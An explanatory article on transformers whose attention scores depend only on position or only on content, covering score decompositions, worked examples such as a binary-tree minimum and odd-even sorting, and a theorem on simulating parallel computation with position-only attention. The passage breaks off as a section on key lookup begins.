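# Training transformers whose attention scores depend only on position or only on content

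## What does it mean to restrict attention scores to position or to content?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or any other symbols. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Their central operation, attention, moves information from one position in the sequence to another. How strongly one position draws on another usually depends on both where the two tokens are and what they are. Position-only attention and content-only attention each use just one of these signals. Factored attention uses both but adds them up separately.

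Researchers restrict attention in these ways partly to find out which signal a task needs, and partly because they expect a restriction that fits the task to help the model learn it. For instance, *Positional Attention* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis et al., 2024) uses position-only scores because in many parallel algorithms the processors exchange data along routes that do not depend on the data.

### From scores to weights

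*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which replaced the recurrent networks then usual in machine translation with attention. The model first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each position has a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

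A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately using the same weights. A token at position 2 can therefore affect what the model computes at position 9 only through attention.

It does so in a few steps. Take the vector xᵢ at position i. Three learned matrices Q, K and V turn it into a query xᵢQ, a key xᵢK and a value xᵢV. The attention score of position i for position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key:

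sᵢⱼ = (xᵢQ · xⱼK) / √d

The query and key vectors have dimension d, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials over all positions, giving attention weights that are positive and sum to 1. The output at position i is the weighted average of the values. In models that write text from left to right, a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

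Each such set of matrices is called a head. A layer usually has several heads in parallel (eight in the original model), and each head adds its own output to the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues observe that which tokens a head moves information from is completely separable from what information it moves. Q and K determine the attention weights. Once the weights are fixed, the value path determines what the head moves. This path consists of V and an output matrix that writes the result back. Position-only, content-only and factored attention restrict only the scores, so the value path can still carry content.

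### How position gets into a score

The formula above does not use the numerical values of i or j. As a result, Li (2026) explains in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, if the input is shuffled, attention without a mask returns the same outputs in the shuffled order. A transformer therefore needs a positional encoding, a vector or rotation that marks each token's position.

Absolute encodings add a vector for each position to the token's embedding. The vectors can come from a learned table or a formula. Vaswani and colleagues used sines and cosines of many frequencies, and found that a learned table did nearly as well. Li shows that the dot product of the sinusoidal encodings for positions m and n is a sum of terms cos((m − n)θ), one for each frequency θ, so it depends only on the distance between the positions.

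Relative encodings make the score depend directly on the distance between the query and the key. Shaw and colleagues (2018) add to each key a learned vector for its distance from the query. The language model T5 uses a simpler method, which learns one number for each range of distances and adds it to the finished score.

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary encoding, which rotates the query and key by angles proportional to their positions instead of adding a position term. In a single plane, a query at position 5 rotates by 5θ and a key at position 3 by 3θ. Rotating both by the same amount doesn't change their dot product, so the score depends on their positions only through the difference, 2θ. A real head has many such planes, each with its own θ. As Li notes, designers usually leave the values unrotated, because position is meant to affect where a head attends, while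 values are meant to carry content.

### Four terms in one product

With absolute encodings, the first layer's input at position i is a sum xᵢ = cᵢ + pᵢ of a content vector and a position vector. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, put this sum into the score and multiplied out. Leaving aside the division by √d, the result is:

(cᵢ + pᵢ)Q · (cⱼ + pⱼ)K = cᵢQ·cⱼK + cᵢQ·pⱼK + pᵢQ·cⱼK + pᵢQ·pⱼK

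In each term the query's side comes first and the key's side second.

- **Content–content** compares what the two tokens are. A pronoun might score names highly wherever they stand.
- **Content–position** links what the query token is to where the key stands. Kitaev and Klein (2018), in *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder*, give the example of a network in which the word "the" always attends to the fifth position.
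- **Position–content** links where the query stands to what the key token is. The last position in a sentence might always attend to a question mark.
- **Position–position** compares two places. Every position might attend to the one before it.

Position-only attention keeps the position–position term and nothing else. Content-only attention keeps only the content–content term. Factored attention keeps these two and drops the cross terms, and unrestricted attention has all four. In the factored design of Ke and colleagues the position term also gets its own pair of matrices, since they saw no good reason to push word meanings and sequence indices through the same projection. (Usage varies: DeBERTa, a language model whose authors speak of disentangled attention, scores with separate content and position vectors but keeps the cross terms and drops position–position.)

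Kitaev and Klein thought the cross terms were of limited use and likely to encourage overfitting. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) instead interprets them as letting a model register that certain words belong in certain positions, so that "river flooded bank" is more plausible than "bank flooded river". Some tasks do need a cross term. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a model on sequences in which numbers are instructions, so that a 2 means "go back two places". A single head that follows this rule must combine the content of the query with the distance to the key, which neither the content–content term, the position–position term, nor their sum can do.

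Relative encodings fit the same scheme with small changes. Shaw's version has a content–content term and a content–position term, with distance in place of absolute position. T5's has a content–content term plus a number that depends only on distance, which makes its first layer factored. Transformer-XL, which carries memory from one segment of text to the next, has four terms but replaces the query's position with learned constant vectors. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) calls the two resulting terms a global content bias and a global position bias, "global" meaning that they are the same for every query.

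In rotary encoding, position multiplies the content instead of adding to it, so there is no separate position term to delete or keep. Leaving out the rotation gives content-only scores. To get position-only scores, one has to replace the queries and keys with constant vectors before rotating them, so that only the angle can vary.

### A three-token example

Suppose the tokens A, B and C stand at positions 1, 2 and 3, and consider a single head at position 3, which can see all three. To keep the arithmetic short, let Q and K leave vectors unchanged and skip the division by √d. The vectors are:

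- content: A = (2, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (1, 0)
- position: p₁ = (1, 0), p₂ = (0, 2), p₃ = (0, 1)

The query has content C and position vector p₃. The content-only scores are the dot products of C with A, B and C, which are 2, 0 and 1. The position-only scores are the dot products of p₃ with p₁, p₂ and p₃, which are 0, 2 and 1. Adding the two sets gives factored scores of 2, 2 and 2. Unrestricted attention includes two more contributions. C has a dot product of 1 with p₁, which raises the score of whatever is at position 1, and p₃ has a dot product of 1 with B, which raises B's score wherever B is.

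Now suppose we swap A and B. The table lists scores and weights for positions 1, 2 and 3, in that order, with weights rounded to two places.

| Scheme | Scores for A B C | Weights for A B C | Scores for B A C | Weights for B A C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-only | 0, 2, 1 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 0, 2, 1 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 |
| Content-only | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0, 2, 1 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 |
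| Factored | 2, 2, 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 4, 2 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 |
| Unrestricted | 3, 3, 2 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 2, 4, 2 | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 |

When the tokens are reordered, the position-only weights stay the same at each position, while the content-only weights move with the tokens, so A has weight 0.67 in both orders. The factored head's weights follow neither pattern because the head has a bias toward A and a bias toward position 2. These biases cancel exactly in the first order. In the second, A is at position 2, so they reinforce each other and A's weight rises to 0.87.

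The terms "position-only" and "content-only" describe a head's scores and are a poor guide to its output. If each token's value is its content vector, the position-only head returns (0.42, 0.67) for A B C and (1.58, 0.09) for B A C. Its output changes because the swap puts different content under the same fixed weights. The content-only head returns (1.58, 0.09) for both sequences. Its weights move with the tokens, so it blends the same tokens in the same proportions, and its output cannot depend on their order.

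The last column of the table holds another small warning. For B A C the position-only and content-only weights are identical, and nobody could tell the two heads apart from that sequence alone. It takes a comparison between orders, and Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turn that comparison into a definition. A head acts positionally on an input if its scores stay put when the earlier tokens trade places, and symbolically if the scores follow the tokens. They prove that a head can do both only if it gives every earlier token the same score. (The converse fails, as the factored head shows: it is perfectly even on A B C and is neither positional nor symbolic.)

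Their "positional" is looser than position-only, though. The test moves the keys and holds the query token fixed, but position-only attention weights must also stay the same when the query token changes. A head that attends two places back when the query token is "2" therefore passes the test, even though changing the 2 to a 3 would shift every weight.

### Past the first layer

The input is a clean sum of content and position only at the first layer. Suppose the position-only head above writes its output to the residual stream, and the second layer computes queries and keys from that stream in the ordinary way. The vector at position 3 then includes (0.42, 0.67) or (1.58, 0.09), depending on the order of A and B, so the second layer's scores also depend on content.

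A strict restriction therefore needs a separate input to the scores at every layer. Back de Luca and colleagues keep a matrix P of positional encodings that never changes, and compute

weights = softmax(PQ · (PK)ᵀ)

in every layer, where ᵀ marks a transpose, while the values come from the previous layer's output. Each head in each layer has its own Q and K, so the weights can differ from layer to layer. For a given input length, however, they are the same for every input. Attention with this property is static attention, and position-only attention is the kind whose fixed pattern comes from training on positions.

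The strict way to make scores depend only on content would be to feed the original token embeddings to the queries and keys of every layer. Leaving out positional encodings is simpler, and a head without them is symbolic on every input under the definition in Urrutia et al. (2025). That definition applies to each head alone, however. With a causal mask, a stack of layers can in theory recover position, because position 1 attends to one token and position 10 to ten.

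Factored models differ in how strictly they separate position from content. Ke and colleagues compute the position term from a fixed set of position vectors and reuse it in every layer, so it never depends on content. Kitaev and Klein's separation is looser. They split each vector into a content half and a position half, and split every matrix to match, including those in the feed-forward part. But the combined attention weights, which depend on content, average both halves of the vector, so from the second layer on the position half holds a mixture of positions that depends partly on the words.

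### Training under a restriction, removing a term, freezing matrices

A training-time restriction applies throughout training, so the rest of the model can adapt to it. For example, the values, the MLPs and the remaining position scores may learn another way to do the task if content cannot affect the attention scores. A test-time ablation removes one signal from a model trained with both, and the model has no chance to adapt. A large drop in performance after ablation therefore shows that this model relied on the missing signal, but not that the task requires it.

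Kitaev and Klein tried both on a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. Training with position-only scores lowered F1, an accuracy measure that runs to 100, by 0.27 points, whereas zeroing the content scores of a finished factored model lowered it by 2.31. The factored model was the better parser to begin with, but a gap of that size is hard to attribute to the difference in baselines.

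Sometimes the two methods have to give the same result. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) trained small models on the N-back task, in which the model reports whether the current letter matches the one N places earlier. The smallest models had one attention layer, no residual stream and no MLP. Their attention scores were factored into one term for the two letters and one for the distance between them. These models reached a sensitivity between 2.15 and 2.67, depending on N, where 0 is chance. When Gong removed the content term from the trained models, sensitivity fell to within 0.04 of zero.

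Taken alone, that is an ablation, and one could reply that the models never had the opportunity to learn another method. Gong proves that retraining would not help. In such a model the decision is a linear function of a weighted average of letters, and if the weights ignore content, the average readout is the same for matches and non-matches, even when all the weight falls on the two letters to compare. But the proof applies only to this architecture. With a residual stream and an MLP after the attention layer, a head that looks N places back can bring the earlier letter to the current position, where the MLP can compare the two.

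Freezing the query and key matrices does not restrict the scores to position or to content. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer called Frozen-QK, in which these matrices keep their random starting values while the other parameters are trained. Its scores still depend on content because the vectors that the matrices multiply depend on content. Training can shape those vectors so that even random matrices yield useful scores. In a second model, MixiT, they used a random mixing pattern that stays the same for every input.

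Frozen-QK scored far higher than MixiT. In one test, the model sees up to 30 key-value pairs and must then give the value for one of the keys. Frozen-QK reached 97.01% and MixiT 11.24%, against 100% for the ordinary transformer. On a k-hop induction task, in which the model finds the last occurrence of a token, reads what followed it and repeats this k times, they scored 96.73% and 48.58%. Frozen-QK thus belongs with unrestricted attention, even though little of its attention machinery could be trained. MixiT's attention pattern is static, like that of a position-only model, but it is random rather than learned from the task. Its failures show what happens when the mixing can neither respond to the input nor improve with training, but they leave open how much a learned position-only pattern would recover.

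## How does a transformer compute when its attention scores see only positions?

A position-only transformer moves content between positions along routes that do not depend on the content. Back de Luca and colleagues call their version the positional Transformer. One of its layers takes a matrix X, with one row of content for each position, and returns a new matrix X′:

Aₕ = softmax(PQₕ · (PKₕ)ᵀ)

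X′ = MLP(concat(A₁XV₁, …, A_H XV_H) · O, X)

The first line gives the attention weights of head h, which come from the unchanging encodings P and from that layer's own Q and K. In the second line, each head mixes the rows of X in the proportions that Aₕ fixes, and the matrix O combines the heads' results. At each position the MLP then receives what the heads delivered, side by side with the position's own row of X. (The usual transformer adds the two together instead.)

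Because the attention weights depend only on position, the attention step is linear. It can copy numbers, average them or multiply them by constants, but it cannot pick the smaller of two numbers. Only the MLP can do that, and it works on one position at a time. So a position-only model has to use attention to bring the right numbers to the same position, then use the MLP to compare them.

### The minimum of eight numbers

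Back de Luca and colleagues find the minimum of n numbers with a binary tree, which works like a knockout tournament and needs log₂ n layers of two heads each. Eight numbers need three layers.

In the first layer, one head at position 2 attends to position 1 and the other to position 2 itself, and the MLP keeps the smaller of the two numbers. The same happens at positions 4, 6 and 8 with their neighbours on the left. In the second layer, position 4 attends to position 2 and itself, and position 8 to position 6 and itself. In the third, position 8 attends to position 4 and itself. At every position without a partner in a given layer, both heads attend to that same position, so its number stays the same. The table shows how one list changes through the layers, with the result of each comparison in bold.

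| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| After layer 1 | 7 | **3** | 9 | **5** | 8 | **2** | 6 | **4** |
| After layer 2 | 7 | 3 | 9 | **3** | 8 | 2 | 6 | **2** |
| After layer 3 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | **2** |

The MLP needs only four hidden units for this. They use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

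min(a, b) = ½ (ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a))

The first two terms together make a + b, and the last two subtract the difference between the numbers, whichever is larger. For 7 and 3 the formula gives ½ (10 − 0 − 4 − 0) = 3. It is exact for any two real numbers, however large, and the same MLP serves at every position and in every layer. Adding the last two terms instead of subtracting them gives the maximum. (One head would in fact be enough here, because the MLP also receives the position's own row directly.)

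Most of the tasks on which Back de Luca and colleagues trained their models are cumulative, so position i must return the answer for the first i numbers. A small change to the routes gives the cumulative minimum. Each position reads from itself and from the position one place back in the first layer, two places back in the second and four places back in the third, wherever such a position exists. After the third layer, the list above has become 7, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2.

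### Odd-even sorting

Odd-even transposition sort compares neighbours in alternating pairs. In the first round the pairs are positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. In the second they are 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, and after that the two arrangements take turns. *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022) presents each round as a layer of minima and maxima. For each pair,

a′ᵢ = min(aᵢ, aᵢ₊₁) and a′ᵢ₊₁ = max(aᵢ, aᵢ₊₁)

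The pairs depend only on the round, so one round fits into one position-only layer. The list 4 3 2 1 takes four rounds to sort, becoming 3 4 1 2, then 3 1 4 2, then 1 3 2 4 and finally 1 2 3 4. Back de Luca and colleagues put the total at n − 1 rounds for n numbers, one too few for this list. *Real-Time Sorting of Binary Numbers on One-Dimensional CA* (2010) gives the correct figure, n.

Unlike finding the minimum, sorting requires the two positions in a pair to produce different outputs, because the left must keep the smaller number and the right the larger. But both positions run the same MLP, which never receives P. If the rows of X hold only the numbers to sort, the MLP's input doesn't indicate whether a position is left or right. In their expressivity proof, Back de Luca and colleagues solve this by including a unique number for each position in the content and having every layer copy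 that number forward. Attention remains position-only because the scores don't depend on these numbers.

Sorting eight numbers this way takes eight layers. Back de Luca and colleagues trained models with only four layers to sort eight numbers, so those models did not learn to run one round of this algorithm per layer.

### Which routes can the scores produce?

Both algorithms assume that a head can put its weight on any position the algorithm requires, which is possible with suitable encodings. To see why, suppose we want a head to have a particular table of positive attention weights, with each row summing to 1. If we set each score to the logarithm of the weight we want, softmax returns exactly that weight. For example, scores of about −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30 give a row with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

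We still need matrices Q and K for which PQ · (PK)ᵀ equals this table of logarithms, which we call S. If P is square and invertible, one solution is to let K be the identity matrix and set Q = P⁻¹S(Pᵀ)⁻¹. A square P is invertible when no position's vector is a weighted sum of the others. For n positions, this requires vectors with at least n entries. The simplest choice is one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the entry for their position and 0 everywhere else. P is then the identity matrix, so QKᵀ is itself the table of scores.

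Softmax weights are never exactly 0 or 1, so a real head can only approach the clean routes of the tree and the sorting algorithm. It gets close quickly, though. If the wanted position has a score of T and all others have −T, Back de Luca and colleagues show that no weight is off by more than n·e^(−2T). With eight positions and T = 5, that is less than 0.0004. The number that the head fetches is then wrong by less than 0.04% of the gap between the largest and smallest inputs. (They describe the tree's minimum as exact, which is strictly true only in the limit.)

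Because P never changes, the same proof works at every layer. Unrestricted attention has no such guarantee after the first layer. It can learn a purely positional pattern at the first layer, as an experiment in *InfoFlow* (2026) shows. A one-layer transformer received ten random vectors and had to return the sum of the first three. After training, an extra token at the end, used to read out the answer, put a weight of 1/3 on each of positions 1, 2 and 3 and none on the rest, whatever the vectors were.

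In deeper layers, the positional encodings may be entangled with content or no longer independent of one another, and the model may be unable to produce some attention patterns. Back de Luca and colleagues suggest that an unrestricted model therefore also has to learn to ignore content when it computes scores and to carry the encodings intact through every layer. They call this explanation speculative.

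Some evidence comes from an unrestricted model that had learned to sort numbers between −2 and 2. It was given eight evenly spaced numbers from 1.75 down to −1.75, and then the same list multiplied by factors of up to 8. Rescaling keeps the numbers in the same order, so a sorting algorithm with fixed routes would not need to change. But the model's attention weights changed dramatically, and in the deeper layers even doubling the numbers was enough. This shows that content influenced the scores, but not that the encodings had degraded, since a head can respond to content even when perfect encodings are available.

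Their comparison also makes the encodings harder than usual to preserve, because both the restricted and unrestricted models used the layer described above, in which the MLP's output replaces the old row. In the unrestricted model, the encodings survive only if the MLP copies them. In a transformer with an ordinary residual stream, they remain unless a later layer overwrites them, so the problem may well be milder there.

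### Four ways to set the weights

Researchers have obtained static attention by learning Q and K on top of fixed encodings, learning the table of scores directly, writing the attention weights by hand, or leaving them random.

Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizer*, replaced the queries and keys in each head with an N × N table of trainable scores, where N is the maximum length. They call this the Random Synthesizer because the table starts with random numbers, which training then changes. Learned Q and K with one-hot position encodings are nearly equivalent, because the scores are then QKᵀ, and any table is the product of two such matrices if they are wide enough.

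The resemblance is closest in a second version, in which Tay and colleagues build the table from two narrow matrices with eight columns each. Row i of one matrix acts as the query of position i, and row i of the other as its key. For a maximum length of 256, each head then has 4,096 trainable numbers instead of 65,536, but it cannot represent some of the patterns that the full table can. The choice of P matters more when the encodings are short or related to one another. With sinusoids, neighbouring positions have similar vectors, so they tend to get similar scores.

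Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) set attention weights by hand in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*. Earlier studies had found that many heads in trained translation models learn simple positional patterns, such as attending to the previous token, so they fixed such patterns in seven of the eight heads in every layer of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence. Three heads put all their weight on the current, previous or next token. The other four spread it over longer stretches, with weights that grow as the cube of the position. In the head for the wider left-hand context, the sixth token gives weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64 to the first four tokens. The eighth head kept ordinary learnable attention, so the encoder was not entirely position-only.

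Attention weights can also be random and frozen, so that neither training nor a designer chooses them. Tay and colleagues tried this by leaving their table at its random starting values. In MixiT, the static model whose retrieval failures were described earlier, Dong and colleagues add random numbers to the identity matrix and shift them so that the weights of each position sum to 1. Each position therefore keeps its own vector and adds a random mix of the others. MixiT does not use softmax, so some of its weights can be negative. It also has no queries or keys to rotate, so it cannot use rotary encoding. Instead, Dong and colleagues add a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so the values carry position as well as content.

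| How the weights arise | Trainable numbers per head | What training can change in the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Q and K on P | 2 × encoding size × head size | Whatever P allows |
| Freely learned table | N² | Every score separately |
| Hand-set pattern | None | Nothing |
| Frozen random matrix | None | Nothing |

The table counts only the numbers that determine the scores. The value matrices and MLPs can still learn in all four designs, and they have to do all the adapting when the attention pattern is hand-set or random. Even a random pattern can be useful to them, because a position that receives eight different blends of eight numbers has, in principle, enough information to recover all eight. But the rest of the model has to separate the numbers before it can do anything else.

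Learning the pattern improved English-to-German translation in Tay and colleagues' experiments. The learned table reached 27.27 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 23.89 for the frozen random table and 27.67 for ordinary attention.

### Fixed routes and convolutions

When attention scores depend only on position, the attention weights are the same for every input, and only the information passed between positions changes. A position-only layer can therefore be seen as a generalised convolution, the operation used in many image-recognition networks.

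A convolution computes each output from a small neighbourhood of inputs, using the same filter at every position. On a row of numbers, the filter (−1, 2, −1) returns 2xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ₊₁, which is large where a number stands out from its neighbours. Three position-only heads can reproduce this filter. They attend to the previous, current and next positions respectively, and their value matrices multiply the numbers there by −1, 2 and −1. The minus signs must come from the value matrices because softmax weights are always positive.

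Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *On the Relationship Between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that an attention layer with enough heads is at least as expressive as any convolutional layer. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) describes the construction for images. It uses one head for each offset in the filter, so a 3 × 3 filter takes nine heads. Each head has a strength setting, which concentrates its attention on a single pixel when large and spreads it over a wider area when small. *ConViT* (2021) uses this correspondence to initialize an image model with attention layers that behave as convolutions before any training.

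Position-only attention can do more than a convolution because a head can look any distance away, and that distance can vary from one position to the next. Each element of a convolution filter has the same offset everywhere. Odd-even sorting needs the offset to vary, since in the first round position 1 looks one place ahead and position 2 looks one place back. Tay and colleagues also note a similarity to MLP-Mixer, an image model that has no attention and mixes positions by multiplying them with a learned matrix. Their learned table does the same, with softmax and several heads added.

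Attention that depends only on position is less limiting than it may seem. Back de Luca and colleagues prove that, with enough layers, it can simulate parallel computers whose communication routes depend on the data.

### Why one-hot encodings limit the length

One-hot encodings make every softmax pattern possible, but they limit a model to a maximum length. When P is the identity matrix, the query of position i is row i of Q and its key is row i of K, so a model built for eight positions has eight rows in each matrix. A ninth position would need an encoding with nine entries and an additional, untrained row in each matrix. A freely learned table has the same limit. Tay and colleagues set a maximum length and cut the table down for shorter inputs.

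Shorter inputs can also cause problems. The table can be cut down for the cumulative minimum because no position attends to later ones, so the first five answers are the same whether or not three more numbers follow. The binary tree, however, produces its answer at position 8, which a list of five numbers does not have. To have a separate route for every length up to n, a model needs encodings that also include the length. Back de Luca and colleagues' construction for this needs vectors with on the order of n³ entries. They found that far fewer are enough in practice, and their models trained on 500,000 lists of one to eight numbers handled all of those lengths.

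More compact encodings restrict the patterns a head can produce. A binary code for eight positions has three entries, each 1 or −1, so a head has only nine free numbers to set 64 scores. With those nine, it can point each position at the one whose code differs from its own in a single place, and three layers of such pairings are enough to find the minimum. But no choice of the nine makes every position from the second onwards give its largest weight to the position before it, because subtracting 1 from a binary number can involve borrowing from the next digit, which a linear map cannot do.

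A three-entry binary code also covers only eight positions. The sinusoidal formula gives a vector for any position, but training fits Q and K only to the lengths it covers, so the attention weights may not be sensible at longer lengths. Back de Luca and colleagues leave encodings for arbitrary lengths to future work. Hand-set patterns avoid this problem because a rule such as "attend to the previous token" applies to a sequence of any length.

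## What can position-only attention express, and how much depth does it cost?

In many parallel algorithms, the data determines which processors communicate with each other, unlike in finding a minimum or sorting. For instance, a processor following a chain of pointers reads an address in its memory and has to fetch the next link from that address. Back de Luca and colleagues prove that position-only attention can simulate such algorithms, and their proof also gives a sufficient number of layers.

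### Simulating parallel machines

Their main result, Theorem 5.1, concerns Massively Parallel Computation (MPC). MPC is an idealised version of MapReduce, a framework for processing very large datasets on many computers. In this model, N machines, each with memory for s words, work in rounds. In each round, every machine computes some function of its memory and then sends messages to other machines, which it may choose based on the data. A machine may send at most s words and receive at most s words per round, and it starts the next round with only the messages it has just received. Local computation is not counted, so the only resources measured are rounds, machines and memory.

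Suppose an MPC algorithm takes R rounds. According to the theorem, there is a position-only transformer that approximates it to any accuracy with 2R⌈log₂ N⌉ layers, 2s heads per layer and N + 1 positions. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. (The machines' local functions must be Borel measurable, a technical condition that practically any function one could write down meets.)

For N = 8, log₂ N is 3, so each round takes 6 layers. For N = 30, log₂ N is about 4.9, which rounds up to 5, so each round takes 10 layers. The table compares these figures with a result for unrestricted attention from Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), who proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that R + 1 layers are enough, whatever the length.

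| Rounds of MPC | Position-only, N = 8 | Position-only, N = 30 | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 layers | 10 layers | 2 layers |
| 3 | 18 layers | 30 layers | 4 layers |

The comparison slightly favors unrestricted attention, because Sanford and colleagues' construction needs vectors whose length grows like s⁴ log N, whereas the position-only one needs about 2s numbers per position. Some of the reduction in depth therefore comes from greater width. The position-only counts leave out one initial layer, which lets the machines compute before they send their first messages. Because the proof pads the number of machines to a power of two, N = 30 requires 32 machines and 33 positions.

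### How fixed wiring delivers any message

The proof passes through an intermediate model, Parallel Computation with Oracle Communication. Its machines also compute freely between rounds, but which machines they receive from, and from which memory slots, depends on the round and not on the data. Back de Luca and colleagues compare MPC to people who deliver their own letters, and the intermediate model to a postal service with set routes and sorting stations. The proof needs a set of routes that can deliver any batch of messages, and a Beneš network provides one.

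Eight machines are numbered from 0 to 7. In each exchange, a machine can keep a packet or pass it to one partner, whose number differs from its own in one binary digit. Partners' numbers differ by 4 in the first exchange, then by 2, 1, 2 and 4. Machine 0 has a message of four packets, A to D, for machine 3. The table shows which machine holds each packet.

| Exchange | Distance to partner | A | B | C | D |
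|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first two exchanges spread the message by halving it each time. The last three collect it, each correcting one digit of the address. Machine 3 is 011 in binary, so in exchange 3 every packet moves to a machine whose last digit is 1, in exchange 4 to one whose middle digit is 1, and in exchange 5 to one whose first digit is 0. A sixth step reassembles the message, which accounts for the six layers.

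Spreading the packets first prevents congestion. Suppose machine 0 has a full load of s words for machine 1, and machine 1 has a full load for machine 3. If the packets went straight to the last three exchanges, both loads would be at machine 1 after the last digit was corrected, and machine 1 has room for only one. Back de Luca and colleagues prove that if every machine first splits in half what it holds for each destination, no machine ever receives more than s words at once.

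But the choice between keeping and passing a packet still depends on its address, which position-only attention cannot read. The MLP solves this by arranging the packets in each machine's memory according to their addresses, so that attention can move fixed slots regardless of their contents. In the spreading phase, the MLP sorts the packets by destination. The wires then send the even-numbered slots one way and the odd-numbered slots the other, which splits every message in half. In the collecting phase, each machine has 2s slots instead of s. The MLP puts the packets to keep in the first half and the packets to pass on in the second, and the wires always carry the second half to the partner.

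Translating this into a transformer takes one position per machine and one head per memory slot, which is why there are 2s heads. The additional position is a sink for slots whose contents have no destination, since softmax weights must sum to 1 and so can't all be zero.

To simplify the argument, the proof assumes that a machine sends any other machine either nothing or at least N/2 packets, and pads shorter messages. If a machine sends single words to many others, padding could multiply the memory by up to N/2. Back de Luca and colleagues state that a more complicated proof can avoid this assumption.

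### What the layer count leaves out

A single MLP has to carry out the local programs of all N machines, using the unique number stored at each position to tell them apart, and the theorem puts no limit on its size. The result is therefore about communication. It would be trivial if s were as large as the whole input, because a single layer could then gather everything at one position and the MLP could do the rest, so the MPC model requires s to grow more slowly than the input.

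Within that limit, the theorem covers tasks where the routing of information seems to depend heavily on content. One example is working out which points in a graph are connected, given a list of its edges. Sanford and colleagues show that unrestricted transformers can do this with depth proportional to log D, where D is the largest distance between two points in the same component. Their result comes from an MPC algorithm, so the theorem implies that position-only attention can also do it, with depth proportional to log D · log N.

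The theorem does not show that the extra factor of log N is necessary. Assuming a well-known conjecture about MPC, Sanford and colleagues prove a lower bound on depth of order log D for models of limited width when D is large. This bound also applies to position-only attention, because machines that can simulate ordinary attention can also simulate attention whose weights are known in advance. The depth that position-only attention needs for this task lies between these two results.

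An algorithm with fixed routes, such as odd-even sorting, avoids the factor because it needs no Beneš network. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. In Back de Luca and colleagues' experiments on the k-hop task, trained position-only models generally did worse than unrestricted ones.

### Imitating an unrestricted transformer

In Remark 5.1, Back de Luca and colleagues say that a position-only transformer can simulate an unrestricted one. For an unrestricted transformer with N positions and L layers, their simulation needs on the order of N² positions and L log N layers.

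The N² comes from Sanford and colleagues, who proved that MPC can simulate transformers, the reverse of their first result. Their simulation gives each token a machine that prepares its query, key and value, and each pair of tokens a machine that computes their score. Other machines pass the vectors around. For 30 tokens, the pairs alone take 900 machines. A position-only model would then need more than 900 positions and at least 20 layers for each round of MPC, and simulating a single attention layer takes several rounds.

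Back de Luca and colleagues caution that the quadratic overhead is a by-product of this particular simulation, and that it arises only when the position-only model has to reproduce the other model's operations. A model that only has to solve the same task may need less overhead.

Regrouping the tokens supports their first point. If the 30 tokens are split into six blocks of five, each of the 36 combinations of a query block with a key block can have its own machine. Each machine computes the 25 scores between its two blocks. For each of its queries, it returns two partial sums, one of the exponentiated scores and one of the values weighted by them. Each token's attention output is the total of its six weighted-value sums divided by the total of its six score sums. This takes 36 machines instead of 900. In general, machines with room for about √N tokens reduce the number needed to about N,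 and their memory still grows more slowly than the input if each token's vectors are short enough.

The 36 machines still compute 900 scores between them, however, and in a position-only transformer the MLPs must do this work. The theorem doesn't count their size. *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) cites proofs that computing the full table of attention weights takes time proportional to N², so it would be surprising if reorganizing the computation could eliminate this work altogether.

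*Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) proves that MPC can simulate transformers in which each query retrieves approximately its nearest keys, instead of scoring all of them, with a number of machines close to linear in N. Combined with Theorem 5.1, this would give a position-only simulation with far fewer than N² positions. The simulation therefore probably doesn't need a quadratic number of positions, though simulating ordinary attention probably does need a quadratic amount of computation.

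### Looking up a key without a causal mask

These simulations are general, and a particular task can require much less depth. Key lookup is a good test because it seems to call for content-based scores. The input is a list of key-value pairs followed by a query, and the model has to return the value whose key matches the query.

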